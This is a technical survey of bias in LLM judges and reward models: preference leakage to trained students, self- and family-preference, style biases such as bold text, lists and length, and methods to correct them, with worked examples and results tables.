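| Relationship of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
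| Same developer but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote new answers, which were used to train another Mistral model. The judge's influence was almost as strong after this extra step. The score was 22.3% when the intermediate model answered prompts it hadn't trained on, so the effect didn't depend on repeated questions. The 2.8% in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro probably made more random errors, which would shrink any gap between them.

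Mixing the judge's answers with human-written ones, or with answers from many other models, lowered the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared. Smaller students tended to have higher scores, perhaps because they copied repeated features such as format more easily than they learned content. For Llama 3 students, the average score fell from 26.8% with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% with 8 billion.

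### Students that learn only from a judge's labels

Li and colleagues ran only one crossed test of labelling. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each choose between two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. They trained one copy with DPO on GPT-4o's choices and another on Gemini's. The preference leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, an average of 5.2%. When models were trained to imitate GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers instead, the average was 23.6%.

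This is the most direct published evidence on whether a judge favours a policy because it was trained on the judge's labels, but it comes from only one student and one pair of labellers, with no error bars or repeated training runs. If the judges' verdicts were independent and the students evenly matched, the standard error of the average would be about 2 points based on the number of questions alone. A score of 5.2% would then be distinguishable from zero, but variation between training runs could easily change that.

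Another result suggests that a score a few points above or below zero may mean little. The researchers also gave each student four examples of a model's answers in the prompt, without any training. The average score was −2.7%, which would mean that judges slightly disfavoured students that had seen the judges' own answers. The experiment supports the conclusion that labels transferred much less favouritism than answers did, but it gives weaker support for any particular figure for labels.

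Labels plausibly have a smaller effect because a labeller only chooses between texts that other models may have written. The labelling prompt also instructed GPT-4o and Gemini to solve each question first and to disregard length, which may have suppressed some of their stylistic preferences. Labels produced with other prompts could transfer more of those preferences.

The result also may not apply to longer training. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with bold text showed that DPO on a fixed set of pairs changes a policy less than repeated rounds of training on new answers. Li and colleagues did not train a separate reward model or use reinforcement learning, so the effect of labels in those settings has not been measured with this method.

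### What a judge responds to

A judge could favour its student because it recognises the student's writing as related to its own. Li and colleagues found little sign that judges can recognise their students' writing. Guessing would be right about half the time. Judges were right 41% to 53% of the time when asked whether a single answer came from their own student, and 30% to 52% of the time when asked which of two answers did.

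The lowest figure, from Llama, is below what guessing would produce. A judge that is right only 30% of the time may be able to tell two students apart but usually attribute the wrong answer to its own student. The test shows that judges can't reliably identify their own students' answers, but it doesn't rule out that they detect a difference.

The differences were certainly there to detect. A small language model called BERT, trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer, was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. To find out which differences affected the judges, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning:

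| Change to the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style nearly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, which is good evidence that presentation matters. But the drop may overstate style's effect, because Qwen rewrote every answer and made it more like its own writing. Even changing the wording lowered this pair's score by 6 points. A rewrite that changed style, format and wording as little as possible would show how much of the drop came from the rewriting itself.

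Content can carry a teacher's preferences as well. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students trained on ordinary task data from a teacher model moved towards the teacher's values, although the data contained no explicit opinion questions. This happened with every student and dataset in the study. These students also learned by imitating the teacher, so the result does not show that a labeller's choices between other models' answers would have the same effect.

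In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each select 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences, instead of writing text, and then score their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, five times the rate of guessing, so the selections differed between models. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, models rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than other models' selections.

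The scores changed with who the models were told had made a selection, while the true source made almost no difference. Models gave an average of about 4.9 when the prompt described a selection as "your own" and 4.5 when it said that another language model had made it. A crossed test should therefore hide the answers' origins, or it may measure the judge's reaction to the description instead of to the answers.

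### Evidence from leaderboards

The real-world evidence for preference leakage is weak. Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, to rankings from human votes in Chatbot Arena. Three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on GPT models' outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on the Arena, and the judge itself ranked one place higher.

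The comparison included 41 models, and the three Vicunas gained four places in total. Ordinary disagreement between two leaderboards could easily cause a shift that small, and the researchers did not report how far unrelated models moved. Vicuna was also trained by imitation, so even a larger shift would be weak evidence about preference labels.

Human-labelled comparisons offer somewhat stronger evidence. Li and colleagues selected pairs involving models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it favoured the target answers 17.8 percentage points more often than the others. However, the paper describes the pairs inconsistently, so it isn't clear whether the target answers came from the related models or from GPT-4 itself. Li and colleagues also used these pairs to test calibration, which adjusts a judge's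 scores for a known bias.

### Self-preference and the quality confound

A related dispute concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answers 80% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Researchers often try to remove this confound by looking only at questions the judge got wrong. If it still prefers its own answer to a correct one, quality can't be the reason.

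Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues showed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) that this isn't enough. When a model can't answer a question, it often can't judge other answers to it either. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of being better than a correct one, and gives another model's wrong answer a 45% chance against the same correct answer. Only 5 percentage points of the apparent self-preference then depend on who wrote the answer.

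The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier kinds of experiment, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, from cases in which a judge was less likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's, and these offset cases in which a substantial preference remained.

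Some larger models were among those exceptions. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The difference for Llama 3.3 70B was 23.3 points. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues compared only answers with the same error, which suggests that the differences didn't arise because other models' wrong answers were less convincing. Self-preference therefore exists in some judges, but simple measurements greatly exaggerate how common and how large it is.

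Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality differently, by pairing answers with nearly equal scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models, and the scores within a pair differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it picked a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The differences ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

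The wide range is evidence against a universal tendency, but two answers with equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini may not be equally good. The two models' scores were only moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.66). A model could therefore appear to favour itself if its answers were better than their scores, or to disfavour itself if they were worse. The subtraction doesn't correct for this, because it averages over other models' answers.

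### Comparing judges on the same answers

It is more reliable to keep the answer fixed and change the judge, as the crossed test does. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) applied this test to four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared every pairing of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured family preference rather than self-preference.

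The researchers first showed how a natural-looking measure goes wrong. It compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others:

| Family | Own judge's support | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

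Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased by this measure, with a difference of 16 points, and the Yi judge looks neutral. However, Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest, and other judges rated them the same way.

Comparing the first and last columns removes this problem. Qwen's and Yi's answers each scored 7.6 points higher with their own judge than with the other judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Two human annotators agreed on the better answer often enough for their verdicts to serve as a separate measure of quality, and controlling for those verdicts did not reduce the effect.

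Judges may favour answers from their own model family largely because those answers are more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under the judge's own model. The average probability per token was about twice as high for answers from the judge's family, and controlling for this probability reduced the family effect by 61%. Predictability may not be the cause, though, because an answer's quality could raise both its probability and its score. Testing this would require an experiment that changes how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

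Judges of images and text show a similar but less certain pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), four Qwen-based judges favoured one another in 9 of 12 combinations. If each combination were equally likely to go either way, at least nine would show favouritism about 7% of the time. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which inherited parts of its training data and methods.

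The largest recent effects come from medicine. In a study dated September, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers. All eight favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

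| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answers | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost all others, but the other judges also usually ranked those answers first or second. Their average rank for them was about 2, so Opus's measured bias could not have been much larger than 1. Qwen usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though not quite as low as the other judges did. Counting how often each judge picked its own answer would have identified Opus as the most biased and missed Qwen's preference for its own answers.

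Removing the scoring criteria left the average effect almost unchanged at 1.26 places, and showing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues found a different result when they described a selection as the judge's own. However, the medical study gave only model names, and a model may respond differently to its own name than to the words "your own".

Because every judge ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap, but differences in the judges' medical accuracy might. A model that wrongly classes a drug as safe may recommend it and then rank that answer highly, while other judges rank it lower because of the error. Doctors could distinguish such errors from a preference for style, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review when they published.

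### Replacing a related judge

In some evaluations, it makes little difference whether a judge comes from the same company as the model under test. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used a majority vote of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether AI agents acted safely. When a judge came from the same company as the model, the researchers replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and repeated the vote. The share of actions judged safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and every confidence interval for these changes included zero.

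This result is compatible with the medical study. A judge in a panel of three can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20% of cases and the third judge is 10 points more lenient in those cases, the final result moves by 2 points. The judges also had a specific question and a written description of the risk, which left less room for stylistic preference than ranking eight medical answers. Combining the votes may therefore have masked a bias in one judge, but the published scores would still be about right.

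Replacing the judge is also a cheap way to check gains from training. *How2Everything* (2026), which concerns step-by-step instructions, used a purpose-built judge to score models before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the same models:

| Model | Gain according to the project's judge | Gain according to GPT-5 | Gain according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
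| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 points | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 points | 8.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10.6 points | 11.1 points | 6.8 points |

On average, the two outside judges' scores showed 86% and 71% of the gain that the project's judge reported. The difference may reflect the project judge's preferences, but it could also reflect stricter scoring by the outside judges. Gemini gave the models much lower starting scores, and its percentage gains over those scores were larger than the project judge's percentage gains over its own.

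A judge can score a related model leniently without exaggerating its improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improved through changes to its instructions rather than training. When judges from the agent's own model family disagreed with Claude Opus 4.8, the family's judges were more lenient. But on the 12 tasks that both scored, Claude's scores showed a larger improvement, 0.129 compared with 0.069 for the family's judges. If leniency raises the scores before and after a change by the same amount, it does not affect the measured gain. It would still skew a comparison with another company's agent, which would not receive the same leniency.

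## Reducing the transfer of style

A developer who finds that a labeller favours bold text can change the preference data, the reward model or the scoring of the finished chatbot. Changing the data or the reward model can alter how the chatbot writes, while changing the scoring only makes the chatbot's score easier to interpret.

### Removing pairs from the data

The most direct way to reduce the transfer is to delete every pair that contains the style feature. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists in UltraFeedback, which removed 57% of the pairs, mostly because lists are common. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either feature, but its accuracy on the four sections of RewardBench was 3.7 to 7.6 points lower than that of a model trained on all the pairs. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller dataset. Training on a random 43% of the pairs would show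 how much.

The researchers conclude that deletion doesn't fully remove the preference, but their results are mixed. One reward model trained on filtered data picked the bold version 57.5% of the time, and another picked it 49% of the time. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so only the first model appears to prefer bold, and only slightly. The lost accuracy is a stronger argument against deletion.

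A filter for lists can keep the pairs in which both answers contain one. In those pairs, the bonus for lists cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model learns little about lists from them. If 35% of answers had lists, independently of one another, deleting every pair with a list would remove 58% of the data, while deleting only the pairs with a list in just one answer would remove 46%. The saving would be larger in practice if answers to the same prompt tend to have similar formatting.

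A developer can also remove only some of the pairs in which just one answer has a list, until lists win and lose equally often, much as Wen and colleagues balanced their data for length. That is a mistake if the answers with lists really were better, because it removes evidence of a real difference in quality from the reward model's training data.

### Adding counterexamples

Another option is to add pairs in which the favoured style loses. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ only in bold text, and the labeller picked the bold version in 895 of them. The fitted bonus for bold text is 2.14. Adding 790 pairs in which the plain version wins brings the bonus to zero. Adding 2,000 instead brings it to −0.86, so the reward model penalises bold text. It is safer to add each new pair twice, once with each version marked as chosen, because this moves the bonus towards zero but never past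 it. However, adding 1,000 new pairs this way would still leave a bonus of 0.54.

OffsetBias, whose pairs set polished wrong answers against correct ones, shows how uneven the results can be. Park and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and some of FsfairX's original data, then blended its weights with FsfairX's. They did not simply continue training FsfairX, because a model trained on new data can forget what it learned before. The preferences for bold text, lists and affirmative tone in this table come from Zhang and colleagues' tests:

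| Test | FsfairX | FsfairX with OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Rejected a wrong answer that was much longer | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer that repeated familiar knowledge | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Picked bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Picked lists | 68.5% | 84% |
| Picked an affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

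The model became much better at rejecting polished answers that contained errors, and its preference for bold text weakened, but its preference for lists grew. Park and colleagues did not design the dataset to correct formatting preferences, so counterexamples aimed at lists might have prevented that increase. They warn that a collection of counterexamples is biased in the opposite direction, and advise combining it with other preference data.

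### Scoring against written criteria

A developer can also replace general verdicts with scores on many narrow criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. For their experiments, a language model scored answers on 89 of the criteria and separately ranked the same answers. The researchers then fitted a weight β to each criterion so that the weighted sum of the scores *s* matched the rankings as closely as possible:

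$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} \beta_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

The labeller's rankings can still pass on unwanted preferences. When Gemma 3 12B was the labeller, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. In an ordinary reward model, such a preference would be spread across billions of parameters, but here the researchers could see the weight directly and replace it with a penalty.

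They tested the penalty by asking the trained chatbots to rate the same text after a user said they liked it or disliked it. For all three models, a stronger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings but did not eliminate it. The penalty also narrowed the gap for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

Written criteria can also keep a preference out of the reward if none of them can express it. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chatbot, while the criteria-based reward passed on little of it. One criterion records whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits. By the same reasoning, a list of criteria that never mentions formatting gives bold text no weight of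 its own. Bold text could still raise the reward if the scoring model gave bold answers higher marks for clarity.

The method takes a lot of computation, because every answer needs dozens of scores and the sycophancy score also requires new answers to altered prompts. The researchers tested it only by using the reward to pick the best answer from a fixed set and then training the chatbot to imitate it. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because it would search much harder for answers that exploit errors in the scores.

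### Separate scores for quality and style

If the labels reward style, a reward model needs some way to account for it. Zhang and colleagues let theirs do so in a separate output. The model gives each answer a quality score *r*<sub>Q</sub> and a style score *r*<sub>S</sub>, and training fits the sum of the two to the labels. A second term in the loss controls which output learns about formatting:

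$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_S) + \lambda\Big(\big|\rho(r_Q, n)\big| - \rho(r_S, n)\Big)$$

Here *L*<sub>BT</sub> is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, *n* is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The second term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with *n* and the style score has a strong positive correlation with *n*. After training, the developer uses only the quality score as the reward.

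The first version worked badly for bold text. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of UltraFeedback's answers, so a batch of 128 might contain one example or none, and the correlation then depends almost entirely on a single answer. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained the feature and skipping the style term in batches without it:

| Training | Picked bold | Picked lists | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
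|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Pairs with bold text or lists deleted | 49% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Separate scores for bold text, ungrouped | 56% | not reported | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Separate scores for bold text, grouped | 54.5% | not reported | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Separate scores for both, grouped | 50.5% | 53% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

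With grouping, the preferences for bold text and lists nearly vanished and accuracy on RewardBench held up. Deletion did much worse on the same data. However, grouping requires training a reward model from scratch, and the developer must know which features to count.

The correction also changed how the reward model ranked existing chatbots by their answers to AlpacaEval's questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and Llama 3 70B fell three places to fifth. Training a chatbot on the corrected scores would be a harder test of the correction, because the chatbot could learn to exploit other features.

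### Removing a direction from the activations

Some corrections work on a finished reward model. Before it outputs a score, a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, its activations. A feature such as length often corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these activations. Fein and colleagues find that direction and remove it in three steps:

1. They take questions with a concise correct answer and a padded version of it, run both through the reward model, and record the activations **h** just before the final score.
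2. They subtract the average activations for concise answers from the average for padded ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction **p**.
3. For each new answer, they measure how far its activations extend along **p** and subtract that part, with α setting the strength of the correction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

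An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows the effect. Let **p** be (0.6, 0.8), and let the reward be the first activation plus twice the second:

| Answer | Activations | Reward | Extent along **p** | Activations after removal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 |
| Padded | (2.0, 1.0) | 4.0 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 |

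The padded answer loses its lead of 2.2 because the two answers differed only along **p**. A real answer that also contained more information would differ in other directions and could keep part of its lead.

For the older DeBERTa reward model, the correction lowered the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Fein and colleagues also used five reward models to choose among 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the link between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. On school mathematics, it raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

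The same method reduced the penalty for hedged answers in all five models and position bias in three. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, when the researchers removed the directions for length, position and hedging together.

The strength, α, has to be chosen carefully because too high a value can reverse the improvement. In one test, Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward models preferred a "high confidence" label on answers they had judged correctly. For a Qwen-based model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at an α of 1 but fell to 0.01 at 1.5. For a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at 1.

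Some preferences don't correspond to a direction that a developer can safely remove. When Fein and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' agreement with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right, or got worse in other ways. They also class sensitivity to a particular model's writing as resistant to removal, because it is entangled with content. Projection may therefore help with length or hedging but is unlikely to remove a preference for GPT-4's phrasing.

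### Editing the reward head or single neurons

When the final layer is linear, with weights **w**, removing a direction from the activations is the same as removing it from the weights. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights directly:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}}{\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

If **c** points the same way as **p** and λ equals α, this gives the same rewards as Fein and colleagues' formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BiasReducer differs mainly in how it finds the direction and when it applies it. It first learns a measure of each feature, such as length or confidence, from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites. The direction **c** is the direction in which the activations vary with that measure. BiasReducer then sets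 the strength separately for each feature, while limiting how much accuracy may fall on held-out preference pairs.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the features that most affect the rewards and combines their edits. This step needs answers and scores but no preference labels. In tests with 100 unlabelled examples, it made the same selection as with the full dataset 89% of the time.

The results are averages over five reward models. RRM, the comparison method, requires further training:

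| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain was on human votes where style conflicts with the voters' choice, but it only raised the models' accuracy to chance. These tests also favour strong corrections, because a reward model that penalised all formatting would do well on them.

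A test on trained chatbots is therefore more informative. The researchers trained two small chatbots with GRPO, once with the original Mistral-based reward model and once with the edited version. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher with the edited version, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. For Llama 3.2 3B, the quality ratings were almost equal, and the answers were 291 words long with the edited version and 318 with the original. Sycophancy also fell for both chatbots, but no people rated the answers.

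In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find neurons whose activity follows one of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fix each neuron at its median value, so that it no longer distinguishes one answer from another. The edits affected 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

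They compared this method with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The other uses a regression to estimate how much of the reward length explains, then subtracts that amount. On RM-Bench's easy part, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on the hard part the wrong one does:

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
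| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron editing | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression mostly reversed the reward model's preference for elaborate answers. The model became much better at rejecting elaborate wrong answers but much worse at accepting elaborate correct ones, with no overall gain. Neuron editing barely changed FsfairX's results on this test.

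Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label pairs for DPO. Across two chatbots and two reward models, seven of the eight AlpacaEval win rates rose, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Weaker style preferences probably do not explain all of these gains. With FsfairX, all four win rates rose, even though the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold text went from 67.1% before editing to 68.3% after. Chance or some other effect of the edit may have contributed.

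### Correcting the final score

AlpacaEval's length correction is easiest to see without its term for the question. If Δ is the difference in length between the policy's answer and the baseline's, the regression estimates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = a + b\,\Delta$$

Suppose a policy answers 800 questions. On 200, its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 55%. On the other 600, they are one unit longer, and it wins 69%. The raw win rate is 65.5%. The log-odds are 0.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6. When Δ is set to zero, the log-odds are 0.2, so the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

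The estimate is less reliable when a policy's answers are always longer than the baseline's, because the regression must then extrapolate to a length difference that never occurs in the data. The regression also treats the whole effect of length as bias, although a longer answer may win because it contains more information. It corrects only for length, so bold text can still raise the score.

A length correction can also reward a policy for being short. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using GRM's labels, the per-character penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Which chatbot appears better therefore depends on which win rate a developer reads. Publishing both win rates and the average length would let readers see the trade-off.

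Style control on Chatbot Arena applies a similar regression to human votes. Each chatbot has a strength θ, and each style feature has a weight γ that all chatbots share:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)$$

where *z* measures the feature in each answer. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time and its answers are always one unit longer. With the length coefficient of 0.238 that Chen and colleagues estimated from Arena votes, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.17, so A's win rate with style controlled is 54%. Because each chatbot has its own strength, the regression can estimate γ partly from cases where the same chatbot writes a longer or shorter answer than usual. This reduces the risk of mistaking a strong chatbot's quality for an effect of its style. But longer answers from the same chatbot may also be better answers.

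### Calibrating or replacing the judge

Li and colleagues tested five ways to correct GPT-4's bias on human-labelled pairs involving models related to it. They measured error bias, which is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly picks the target answer than wrongly rejects it. For example, if GPT-4 picks the target in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and rejects it in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred the target, the error bias is 30 − 12 = 18 points.

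| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a held-out set | 7.3 |

Only calibration with a held-out set made a large difference. This method uses separate examples to estimate how far the judge's scores favour one side, then adjusts them to compensate. Paraphrasing did not help, but in a separate experiment, rewriting answers specifically to remove their style nearly halved the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

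A judge can have a low error bias and still be inaccurate. If GPT-4 made 21 mistakes in each group of 100, its error bias would be zero, but it would still be wrong as often as before. Calibration therefore improves an overall win rate more than it improves individual verdicts. The adjustment may also fail on a new kind of question or a new chatbot, so the held-out examples should resemble those in the evaluation.

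A developer with access to a judge's weights may also be able to correct individual verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small classifier on judges' activations to predict human labels. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, 50 open-weight judges were right 45.6% of the time on average, while the classifier was right 84.6% of the time. Much of this gain came from surface cues, since picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% there. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other measured surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%.

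The classifier's advantage over the judges was much smaller or absent on ordinary comparisons. On Arena votes, the classifier scored 63.1% and the judges scored 61.6% when they saw the answers in both orders. On HH-RLHF, the classifier did slightly worse than the judges. Reading activations is therefore most useful where style strongly predicts which answer is right or wrong.

A judge from another model family should reduce favouritism specific to the labeller's family, since Li and colleagues measured less preference leakage with less closely related judges. It does not correct preferences that both judges share, and it may add some of its own. It also does not change the formatting the chatbot has already learned.

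### When a correction moves the problem

The most serious objection to these remedies is that a chatbot may switch to another shortcut when one is removed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is hard to avoid when developers correct one feature at a time, because style features correlate with one another and with quality. Three of them, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also helped develop the projection method.

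In an invented example, a reward model adds a bonus for length and another for confidence to three answers about why bread goes stale:

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Original reward | Reward without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and careful | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Padded but mostly right | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Short, confident and partly wrong | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

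The original reward scores the padded answer highest. Removing the length bonus eliminates the advantage of padding, as intended, but the confident answer then scores highest and quality falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in a real chatbot. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, using four random seeds per setting. Without a length penalty, the chatbot's expressed confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) stayed at their original levels. With a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these problems.

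The penalty was so severe that 100 extra tokens could outweigh a large difference in quality, since a lead of 4 points corresponds to a 98% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. Shorter answers also leave less room for caveats and intermediate steps, which could raise confidence and lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can do harm, but not how often a mild correction would.

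Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a benchmark's fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. These outcomes differ in what the chatbot writes after training, which the benchmark doesn't contain. They also surveyed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reports enough evidence to establish that the correction succeeded.

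Corrections have gone too far in other studies as well. Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models, whose developers had curated the data against length bias, now penalise long correct answers. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 9B's answers averaged 1,507 characters before preference training and 1,400 after training on GRM's labels with the length penalty, so the correction more than cancelled the growth in length.

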